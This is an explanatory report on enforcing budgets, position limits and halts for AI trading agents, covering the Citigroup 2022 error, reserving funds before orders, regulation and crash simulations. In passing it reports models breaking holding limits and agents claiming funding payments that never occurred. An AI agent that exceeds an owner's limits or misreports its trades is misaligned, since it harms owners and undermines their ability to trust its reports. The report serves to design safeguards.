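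Models, especially GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max, repeatedly broke the limit on holdings of a single asset. Often they tried to apply the rule but miscalculated how large the position would be after the trade, because they combined the existing holding, the new order and price changes incorrectly. Some models also complied without much checking. Many of DeepSeek's compliant decisions, for example, contained little explicit reasoning about the rules, and some relied on wrong figures for its own portfolio. The test covered only one month, and newer models may calculate better, but ordinary software does this calculation reliably if it has the right inputs, so an owner doesn't need to depend on a model for it.

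Prediction Arena, which Wang and colleagues cite on this point, adds little because much of the risk guidance in its prompts was too general to clearly violate. That guidance encouraged the models to calculate expected profit and think about position sizes, whereas the 15% cap was a number that software could check.

A setting on a screen may not be a hard limit either. Written strategies overrode the frequency setting in Barton and colleagues' fleet, but in an earlier system from the same developer, agents mostly followed the setting. Agents on the lowest activity setting in that system traded in 3.95% of their turns when their written instructions strongly encouraged trading, compared with 1.51% otherwise. Both systems offered the same five sliders, so a customer could not have told from the controls whether agents would follow the setting.

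Some prototypes use a language model to turn a written policy into limits that software can enforce. Xia and colleagues warn that this adds unpredictability to a part of the system that should be completely predictable. An owner who does this should check the resulting limits before use and store them where the model can't rewrite them.

### Citigroup, May 2, 2022

A warning that the recipient can dismiss is not much better than an instruction. On May 2, 2022, a trader at a Citigroup subsidiary in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but instead created orders to sell $444 billion. The mistake did not involve AI, but the orders triggered both warnings and hard limits, so we can compare them. The main sources are the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), in which the UK's conduct and prudential regulators explain why they fined the firm.

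The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600. The trader then checked the field that normally shows the basket's value, but a price feed was down and the software had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

Next, a single window displayed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five came from hard blocks, which the trader could not override, and the rest from soft blocks. The trader overrode all the soft blocks at once. One of them was a $100 million limit on the total value of a basket, but because of the missing price, its warning showed only that the total could not be found. A final window showed the total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

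The hard blocks applied to individual stocks. They stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion because each exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares. The other 291, which averaged about $670 million, passed. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on the total value of a basket, but the London desk did not. According to the FCA, such a block would have cancelled every order in the basket.

The execution software rejected seven more orders and began selling the rest in small pieces, which gave Citigroup time to react. Other controls suspended 242 of the orders as they executed. The team that normally monitored these trades was on leave, and the cover team did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The trader noticed that the desk's position was wrong and cancelled the basket 14 minutes after submitting it, at 9:10. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of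 European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two fines totalled about £61.6 million.

A hard limit also has to be low enough. The New York block was set at $4 billion, so it would have allowed a basket 69 times the intended size. Another control suspended trading in a stock when its price moved too far, but Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

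Citigroup had also lost money earlier when staff worked around a hard limit. In May 2018, it needed to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price to transfer a client's position from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. According to the PRA, staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and got the first part, for 2 million shares, into the closing auction. Without the matching sale, the purchase pushed up the share price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

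An agent could also split a refused order, but every part would still count toward the budget and the position limit. If the software refuses one order in a pair, it should refuse the other too.

### Checking an order and reserving the money

A hard limit has to work while prices are changing and other orders are waiting to fill. Suppose the agent has spent $2,500 in the last 30 days, has no other orders open and holds $600 of a company's shares. It now wants to buy four more shares at a quoted price of $50. The software handles the order in six steps:

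1. **Value the order at a pessimistic price.** For a limit order to buy, this is the limit price. For a market order, the software adds a margin to the latest quote. At $52 a share, the order counts as $208, which is below the $250 order cap.
2. **Lock the account record.** No other order can use the record until the software releases it.
3. **Test both limits.** Spending would rise to $2,708, below the $3,000 budget, and the projected position would be $808, below the $1,000 limit.
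4. **Reserve $208 against both limits.** The software saves the reservation and then releases the lock.
5. **Send the order.** It carries a unique identifier, so the software can look it up later.
6. **Correct the record.** If all four shares fill at $50.50, the purchase costs $202 and the other $6 becomes available again. If only three fill and the agent cancels the rest, the purchase costs $151.50 and $56.50 becomes available.

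The software has to reserve the money before it sends the order. If it sent the order first and then crashed, the agent could buy shares that never counted toward the budget. If it reserves first and crashes between the two steps, at worst $208 stays unavailable until someone investigates.

The last step depends on what the broker reports about the order itself. In one of Barton and colleagues' tests, 14.9% of tool calls failed even though the connection reported success. If the broker gives no clear answer, the software should keep the reservation and look up the order. Raven-Agent shortens the wait by using "fill or kill" orders, which fill completely at once or are cancelled.

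The record can't safely rely on the agent's own description of its trades. Some of Barton and colleagues' agents reported earning funding payments in a simulation that paid none. Zhang and colleagues' software instead checked balances and positions against the exchange after every trading cycle.

A market order can still cost more than the pessimistic estimate if the price jumps. The software should record the full amount and refuse further purchases if the total is over the limit. A limit order avoids this problem, though it may not fill.

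If the owner also wants a stop-loss on each position, the software should send it together with the purchase. In one 48-hour period, an error in Barton and colleagues' system left 24 of 35 new positions without protective exit orders, because the system requested those orders separately and the requests failed after the purchases had gone through.

### Two agents with the same $250 of room

Without the lock, two agents that share the $3,000 budget can spend the same money. If they have already spent $2,750 and each tries to buy $250 of shares at the same moment, both can spend the remaining $250.

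| Step | Without a lock | With a lock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The check for agent A reads $2,750 | The check for agent A locks the record and reads $2,750 |
| 2 | The check for agent B reads $2,750 | The check for agent B waits |
| 3 | A's order passes, for a total of $3,000 | A's order passes, and the software reserves $250 and releases the lock |
| 4 | B's order also passes, for a supposed total of $3,000 | The check for agent B reads $3,000, including the reservation |
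| Result | The agents spend $3,250 | The software refuses B's order |

With ten agents, spending could reach $5,250. A single agent can cause the same problem by sending several orders at once.

The software needs the lock only while it reads the record, checks the limits and saves the reservation, which should take a fraction of a second. Holding the lock until the order fills could block every other purchase for hours. All the agents also have to use the same record. If each had its own copy, they could overspend even if every copy had a lock.

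### Orders to refuse and orders to let through

The software should refuse any purchase it can't value. Counting a missing price as zero would let an order of any size pass, and a price of −1 would reduce the total with each purchase. The software can look for a second price before refusing. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of its findings about brokers, recommends choosing reference prices, such as the last sale and the previous day's close, so that another is available if one is missing.

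An old price can also be misleading. In Prediction Arena, the software fetched prices at the start of each cycle, so they could be out of date by the time a model placed an order. The owner of the example account might refuse any purchase if the latest quote is more than a minute old.

Cancellations should always pass, because they only prevent trades. However, the reservation has to stay until the broker confirms the cancellation, since the order could fill in the meantime. Sales that reduce a holding should also pass the budget and position checks, even when a price feed is down and the software can't value them.

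The software still has to check that a sale reduces the agent's position. Citigroup's mistaken basket consisted entirely of sell orders, so an exemption for all sales would have let through the full $444 billion. If the agent holds 20 shares and has an open order to sell 15, only five more count as a reduction, because selling more than that could leave the account short.

### Adding up accounts and venues

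A broker's limit covers only purchases made through that broker. If the owner sets a $3,000 budget at each of two brokers, the agent can spend $6,000. One solution is to divide the $3,000 between them, for example $1,800 at the first broker and $1,200 at the second. The per-company position limit needs to be divided too, for example into $600 and $400.

These smaller limits have to add up to no more than the total, and the agent can't transfer an unused allowance from one broker to the other. If the agent has reached its $1,800 limit at the first broker but spent only $500 at the second, the first broker should still refuse the next purchase, because it can't tell whether the agent is about to spend the remaining $700 at the second.

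To move $500 of unused room from the second limit to the first, the owner should lower the second to $700, wait for confirmation and then raise the first to $2,300. Raising the first limit before lowering the second would briefly allow $3,500 of spending.

The alternative is one program that checks every order before it goes to either broker. This lets the agent spend the budget wherever it finds the best trade, but the program has to track all activity at both brokers. If it loses its connection to one of them, it should keep counting the last known holdings and reservations there instead of treating them as zero.

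FINRA found that some professional firms relied too heavily on stand-alone systems without considering their controls together. The PRA criticized Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time and never following an order through all of them. An owner can test the $250 order cap by submitting a $260 order directly to the checking software and confirming that the software refuses it. It is best to bypass the agent for this test, because an agent that follows its instructions may never send the order.

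### What regulators require of firms

US brokers have had to check orders against preset limits since 2011. The SEC (2010) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, after some brokers let customers send orders to exchanges unchecked. To illustrate the danger, the SEC described a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. In two minutes, it would enter 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

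The rule applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system. They must have controls designed to block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, or that appear to be mistakes, before those orders reach the market. Each firm must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, but it can assign some of them to another registered broker that is better placed to carry them out. The firm must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

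The EU's RTS 6, a 2017 regulation for investment firms that use trading algorithms, requires pre-trade limits on the price, value and volume of orders. Firms must also be able to cancel all their unfilled orders immediately in an emergency. The UK rules that Citigroup broke require suitable trading limits and systems that prevent erroneous orders.

FINRA's 2026 findings show that firms can have the required limits and still set or manage them badly. Some chose thresholds that were unreasonable for their business, or could not show why they had chosen them. Others had no reliable process for restoring limits they had raised temporarily, or left certain types of order out of their checks. Some let an exchange set their thresholds. Where staff can override a block, FINRA recommends that they record their reasons and that a supervisor review them separately. These findings do not mention AI agents,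 although FINRA warned elsewhere in 2026 that agents may go beyond what a user intended.

All these rules bind financial firms, and none requires an agent's owner to set a budget or a language model's developer to build one in. The owner gets some protection from a broker's checks for erroneous orders, such as refusing a price far from the current quote. But the financial limits in the SEC rule are meant to limit the broker's own exposure and the risk to markets. If an agent has $10,000 in cash and spends it all on one company's shares, the broker takes on little risk because the shares are fully paid for, even if the owner wanted to spend only $1,000. The rule also covers only securities, so it does not apply to trades in crypto tokens that are not securities.

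## What limits cost, and what they do when many agents trade together

A single account shows how each limit works, but not how the limits affect a stock that many agents hold. One agent's sale lowers the price, and the others may then sell too. The most direct evidence on this comes from a simulation in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* by Wang and Saxena (2026), who also examined the options-trading systems.

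### Fifteen designs and seven code releases

Before running the simulation, the two researchers checked which safeguards published trading agents have. From 127 candidate papers, they selected 15 that describe an agent in enough detail to assess. None earned full credit for containing losses, and six earned partial credit. FinMem, for example, becomes more cautious after losing money but has no fixed loss threshold. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without first waiting for the language model, and TradingAgents, the most widely used of the designs, took over four minutes per decision in its fastest configuration.

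Seven of the 15 designs have official code, and none of the seven enforces a stop-loss, position limit or drawdown limit outside the model. TradingAgents has a stop-loss field, but the model fills it in and no code acts on it. FinAgent includes a stop-loss strategy that the program never runs. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither.

None of the seven releases can send an order to a broker, so their developers had little reason to add limits on orders. The danger arises when someone connects a release to a real account and assumes it includes the limits described in its paper. The audit relied heavily on a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which read each release three times and reached the same rating in 56 of 63 cases. The model had already seen the researchers' ratings of the papers, which may have influenced it, but a separate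 text search also found no code for submitting orders.

### How three models respond to bad news

To simulate many agents, Wang and Saxena first measured how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash trade a single position. Each model received 108 market snapshots three times. Each snapshot showed recent prices, a holding of 300 shares and its profit or loss so far. Half also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounting.

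DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. They nearly always sold the whole position. Without the report, the models differed more. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen 6% and the position was already losing money. Gemini often bought more after a fall if it had just bought the shares, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

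The models also traded on real hoaxes. All three sold every time they were given a version of the fake press release that cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 2000. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when given a false tweet naming Barack Obama, which was posted from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013. Most of its other replies identified the hack or called the tweet a hoax. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases. It seems to have memorized the event, which would not help it recognize a new hoax.

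### A market with 400 agents

One stock trades in the simulated market for an hour. The stock is always worth $100, and "value traders" buy when the price is lower and sell when it is higher. They buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. Steadily selling *s* shares a second therefore pushes the price down by about *s*/80 dollars, where the value traders buy as fast as the seller sells.

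Each agent starts with 300 shares, worth $30,000, and makes a decision every four minutes, with the agents' decisions staggered. It buys or sells with the probabilities measured for one of the three models. Ten minutes into the hour, one of three shocks begins:

- **Fake headline.** The report of an SEC investigation reaches about 93% of the agents. Without any agents in the market, the price falls 0.1%.
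- **Sell program.** An outside trader sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes. That is 200 a second, so the formula predicts a fall of $2.50, and the simulated fall is 2.6%.
- **Outside crash.** An outside trader sells 220,000 shares over five minutes. The predicted fall is $9.17 and the simulated fall is 9.2%, similar to the US flash crash of 2010.

The researchers ran each combination of shock, model and controls 50 times. They used the same 50 sets of random price movements for every combination, so differences in the results came from the agents and the controls. They defined a flash crash as a fall in price to at least 5% below the stock's value.

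The study tested three controls. An automatic freeze blocks new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute, without consulting the language model. The "hard limits" combine a per-position limit of 300 shares with a loss halt, which stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position. The third control prevents agents from acting on a headline until a second source confirms it.

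The table shows the average of the largest price falls with 400 DeepSeek agents, which reacted most strongly to falling prices.

| Controls | Fake headline | Sell program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Second source only | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
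| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The agents hold 120,000 shares in total, the same amount as in the sell program, but after the headline they sell most of these within about four minutes, faster than the value traders can absorb them. The headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and all runs with 300 or more.

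Hard limits alone stopped the agents from deepening the outside crash and nearly stopped them from deepening the fall caused by the sell program. But 6% of headline runs with 400 agents still crashed, because many agents sold before they had lost enough to trigger the halt. Adding the freeze prevented these crashes. With the freeze in place, hard limits did not change the average fall for any of the three models.

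### Which part of the hard limits worked

The loss halt probably accounted for most of the hard limits' effect. The 300-share position limit equaled the agents' starting holdings, so an agent could not buy until it had sold something. When Wang and Saxena raised the limit to 600 shares, the average falls under the hard limits changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. They did not test the loss halt without a position limit, but a limit that blocks only purchases could hardly stop a crash caused by sales.

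A position limit can still help by reducing how much the agents hold when the bad news arrives. With the example account's $1,000 limit, 400 agents would hold at most $400,000 of the stock at cost, compared with $12 million in the simulation. It would take 12,000 such accounts to hold as much. This benefit is inferred from the size of the holdings, since every simulated agent started with a large position.

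The simulation did not include a cumulative spending budget. The example account's budget counts only purchases, so it would not have blocked any of the sales, even if the allowance shrank as the account lost money. A budget might do more to slow a rush to buy, such as the one in Barton and colleagues' earlier trial, when 1,544 agents bought the same token within an hour. But if thousands of agents have budgets that reset on the first of the month, they could all resume buying at once, whereas a rolling window avoids that shared reset.

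### Halting and selling have opposite effects

A loss halt, which keeps the shares, and a stop-loss, which sells them, can have very different effects at the same threshold. When Wang and Saxena replaced the 3% halt with a 3% stop-loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first forced sales pushed other agents past their thresholds, whose sales then triggered still more. Stop-loss orders bypassed the freeze, so all 150 outside-crash runs collapsed even with it on.

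The simulation probably exaggerates the danger, because every agent used the same 3% threshold. Real investors buy at different prices and choose different thresholds, so their forced sales would be more spread out. But if a popular agent service gave every customer the same default stop-loss, the sales could bunch together.

A stop-loss can also help an individual owner. In Barton and colleagues' main fleet, 43% of positions gained at least 3% at some point within 24 hours, but about half of those closed at a loss. Closing positions automatically at preset levels would have improved results by an estimated 0.39% per position, or about $20 on a $5,000 position. Most of the fleet's trades were simulated and filled at the quoted price no matter how many agents were selling, so the estimate omits the effect of their selling on the price, which caused the collapses.

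If an owner uses a halt instead of a stop-loss, a company's bankruptcy could wipe out the whole holding, so the position limit matters more. The owner should also be able to sell by hand while the agent is halted.

In the simulation, the freeze and the loss halt worked because they blocked sales, which conflicts with the rule that the example agent should always be able to sell. It makes sense for a single owner to keep that rule, because halting one agent out of 400 would barely affect the price and would let the other 399 sell first. A broker could freeze all its customers' agents together, which would do much more to stop a crash.

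A halt could also trap customers in a stock whose price should fall. Wang and Saxena tested this by cutting the stock's true value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With the freeze and hard limits, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value. But the value traders knew the new value immediately. After real bad news, nobody may know what the company is worth, and a halt could leave investors holding the stock as its price keeps falling.

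### How far the simulation applies to real markets

The crash depended on how closely the agents' sales coincided. When each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, the headline crashed the market in only 13% of runs with 400 DeepSeek agents, but still in 97% with 600. Giving the agents different investor personalities, such as a retiree or a day trader, reduced the crash rate from 92% to 4% with 200 agents but did not reduce it with 400. In each of the 15 market settings tested, the freeze and hard limits kept the largest average fall within 1.1 percentage points of the level without agents.

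The researchers also checked whether fixed probabilities were a fair substitute for a live model. For the ten minutes after the headline, Luna made each agent's decisions individually, using prices that the agents' own sales had moved. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and all five runs with 400, the same as with the fixed probabilities.

These agent counts are for a thinly traded stock. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. Wang and Saxena point out that this is about 1% of the agent accounts Robinhood reported in September. But those 1,500 agents would each need $30,000 of the same stock, or $45 million in total. By Finder's figures, Robinhood's agent accounts average about $8,000 of trading volume each.

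Exchanges have their own safeguard, Limit Up-Limit Down, which pauses trading in a stock if its price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average. In 300 runs of the simulation with 200 or 400 agents, it never paused trading after the headline, because the sales were spread over four minutes and the average fell along with the price. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the band reduced the price drop only from 9.6% to 8.2%.

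Evidence that real agents behave this way is mixed. In the earlier trial, Barton and colleagues recorded 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten agents sold within ten minutes. That threshold is low for a group that carried out roughly 300,000 blockchain actions in 21 days, or about 99 every ten minutes. And 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods when other agents were trading in the opposite direction. The stronger sign of herding is that the average overlap between two agents' portfolios, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.30 to 0.47. But all the agents ran on the same model and could choose from only 12 tokens, so a more varied group might herd less.

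### When refusing a trade costs money

A refused trade costs the owner money only if it would have made a profit, and many agents' trades don't. In one week of August 2026, 41% of completed trades in Barton and colleagues' main fleet made money, compared with 50% for a sample of retail traders on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. Only 15% of the agents active that week were in profit, compared with 53% of the retail accounts. From June 8 to July 26, the fleet lost about $148,000 before fees and $217,000 after, so fees made up almost a third of the loss. For agents like these, a budget that blocked trades would probably save money on average.

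Prediction Arena's 15% cap can't show what a limit costs, because no model traded without it. Xue provides more direct evidence from a rule-based agent that followed price trends and news to trade three simulated assets. The software reduced any position above the limit.

| Position limit, as share of account | Return | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24.3% | 1.8% |
| 35% | 42.3% | 2.5% |
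| 50% | 45.9% | 2.6% |

The agent's return fell by almost half under the strictest limit, probably in large part because it held cash while its strategy was doing well. With only three assets, a 20% limit on each prevents the agent from investing more than 60% of the account. With 20 assets to choose from, the same limit would not force it to hold any cash. The test also changed the turnover limits along with the position limit, and each figure is an average of only three runs.

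Xue also compared the agent with and without its limits in 120 simulated markets. The limits reduced the average return by 4.5 percentage points and the largest drawdown by 1.5 points. Results on real prices for the S&P 500, Bitcoin and Ether varied much more.

| Two-year period | Return with limits | Return without | Largest drawdown with limits | Largest drawdown without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
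| 2021–2023 | −15.9% | −35.1% | 36.6% | 51.0% |
| 2022–2024 | 15.1% | 43.9% | 25.3% | 29.3% |
| 2023–2025 | 34.7% | 53.6% | 27.4% | 26.8% |
| 2024–2026 | 2.1% | 39.5% | 19.6% | 15.6% |

The limits helped most in the first period, when prices fell sharply. In the last two periods, the agent had lower returns and larger drawdowns with limits than without them. One possible reason is that the limits applied to turnover, so they slowed the agent's exit from losing positions as well as its purchases. The four periods overlap, so they are not independent tests.

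Other recent experiments give less direct evidence. *Inside the Trading Loop*, by Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026), tested a system that changes its cash reserve according to language-model reports. In replays, keeping the reserve constant gave similar returns, which suggests that a fixed rule for total exposure need not reduce returns much. *TrustTrade* (2026) found that agents that invested their full allocation had higher returns and larger drawdowns than agents that invested part of it. That experiment used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and compared ways of allocating money rather than enforced limits. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary only a position limit or only a spending budget and report both returns and drawdowns.

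Buying options as insurance is an alternative to holding less, but it can be expensive. *LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models that used options to protect a portfolio in a simulation of 2025 markets. Seven reduced the average largest drawdown, by 1.5 to 9.2 percentage points. All eight earned 3 to 14 points less than they would have by holding the same portfolio without options. An owner who buys fewer shares also gives up gains, but doesn't have to pay for protection.

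### False halts, blocked rebalancing and split orders

An automatic freeze sometimes stops trading when nothing is wrong. In a calm hour of the simulation, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. At ten minutes each, Gemini's halts would take up about 24 minutes of the hour. Requiring a larger fall to trigger the freeze reduced the averages to 0.2 halts for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. With that setting and the hard limits, the average falls after the three shocks were still within 1.5 percentage points of those without agents.

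The position limit had a larger effect on ordinary trading. Gemini agents traded 9.8% of their holdings in a calm hour without controls, but only 4.1% with the freeze and the 300-share limit. With a 600-share limit, they traded 9.8% again. The 300-share limit blocked many trades but barely reduced the crashes.

Limits can also interrupt rebalancing. Suppose the example agent wants to sell $1,000 of one company's shares and buy $1,000 of another's, but has only $250 left in its budget. The sale goes through, but the agent can buy only $250 of the new shares, so $750 stays in cash until more of the budget becomes available. If the market rises 2% in the meantime, the owner misses a gain of about $15. The agent can avoid an accidental half-finished trade by checking the remaining budget before it sells.

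An owner who wants regular rebalancing should allow for it in the budget. Moving a fifth of a $5,000 portfolio each month uses a third of the $3,000 budget.

The cost of splitting orders depends on how the broker charges. With the $250 order cap, a $1,000 purchase takes four orders. If the broker charges 0.1%, the fee is $1 whether the agent sends one order or four. If it charges $1 an order, splitting the purchase raises the fee from $1 to $4. The asset's price may also move between orders, in either direction.

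Small costs can matter a lot to an agent that trades often. Luo and colleagues had the same eight models trade options that expired the same day. When the simulation assumed almost no cost from the gap between buying and selling prices, three models made a small average profit. With a more realistic cost, all eight lost money on average, and the overall average loss rose from 0.22% to 0.45%.

Splitting sales can help prevent a crash when many agents hold the same stock. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the fake headline crashed the market in about 90% of runs when 200 agents each sold everything in one order, but in none when each agent split its sale into four orders over four minutes. With 400 or more agents, the market crashed in every run even when they split their sales.
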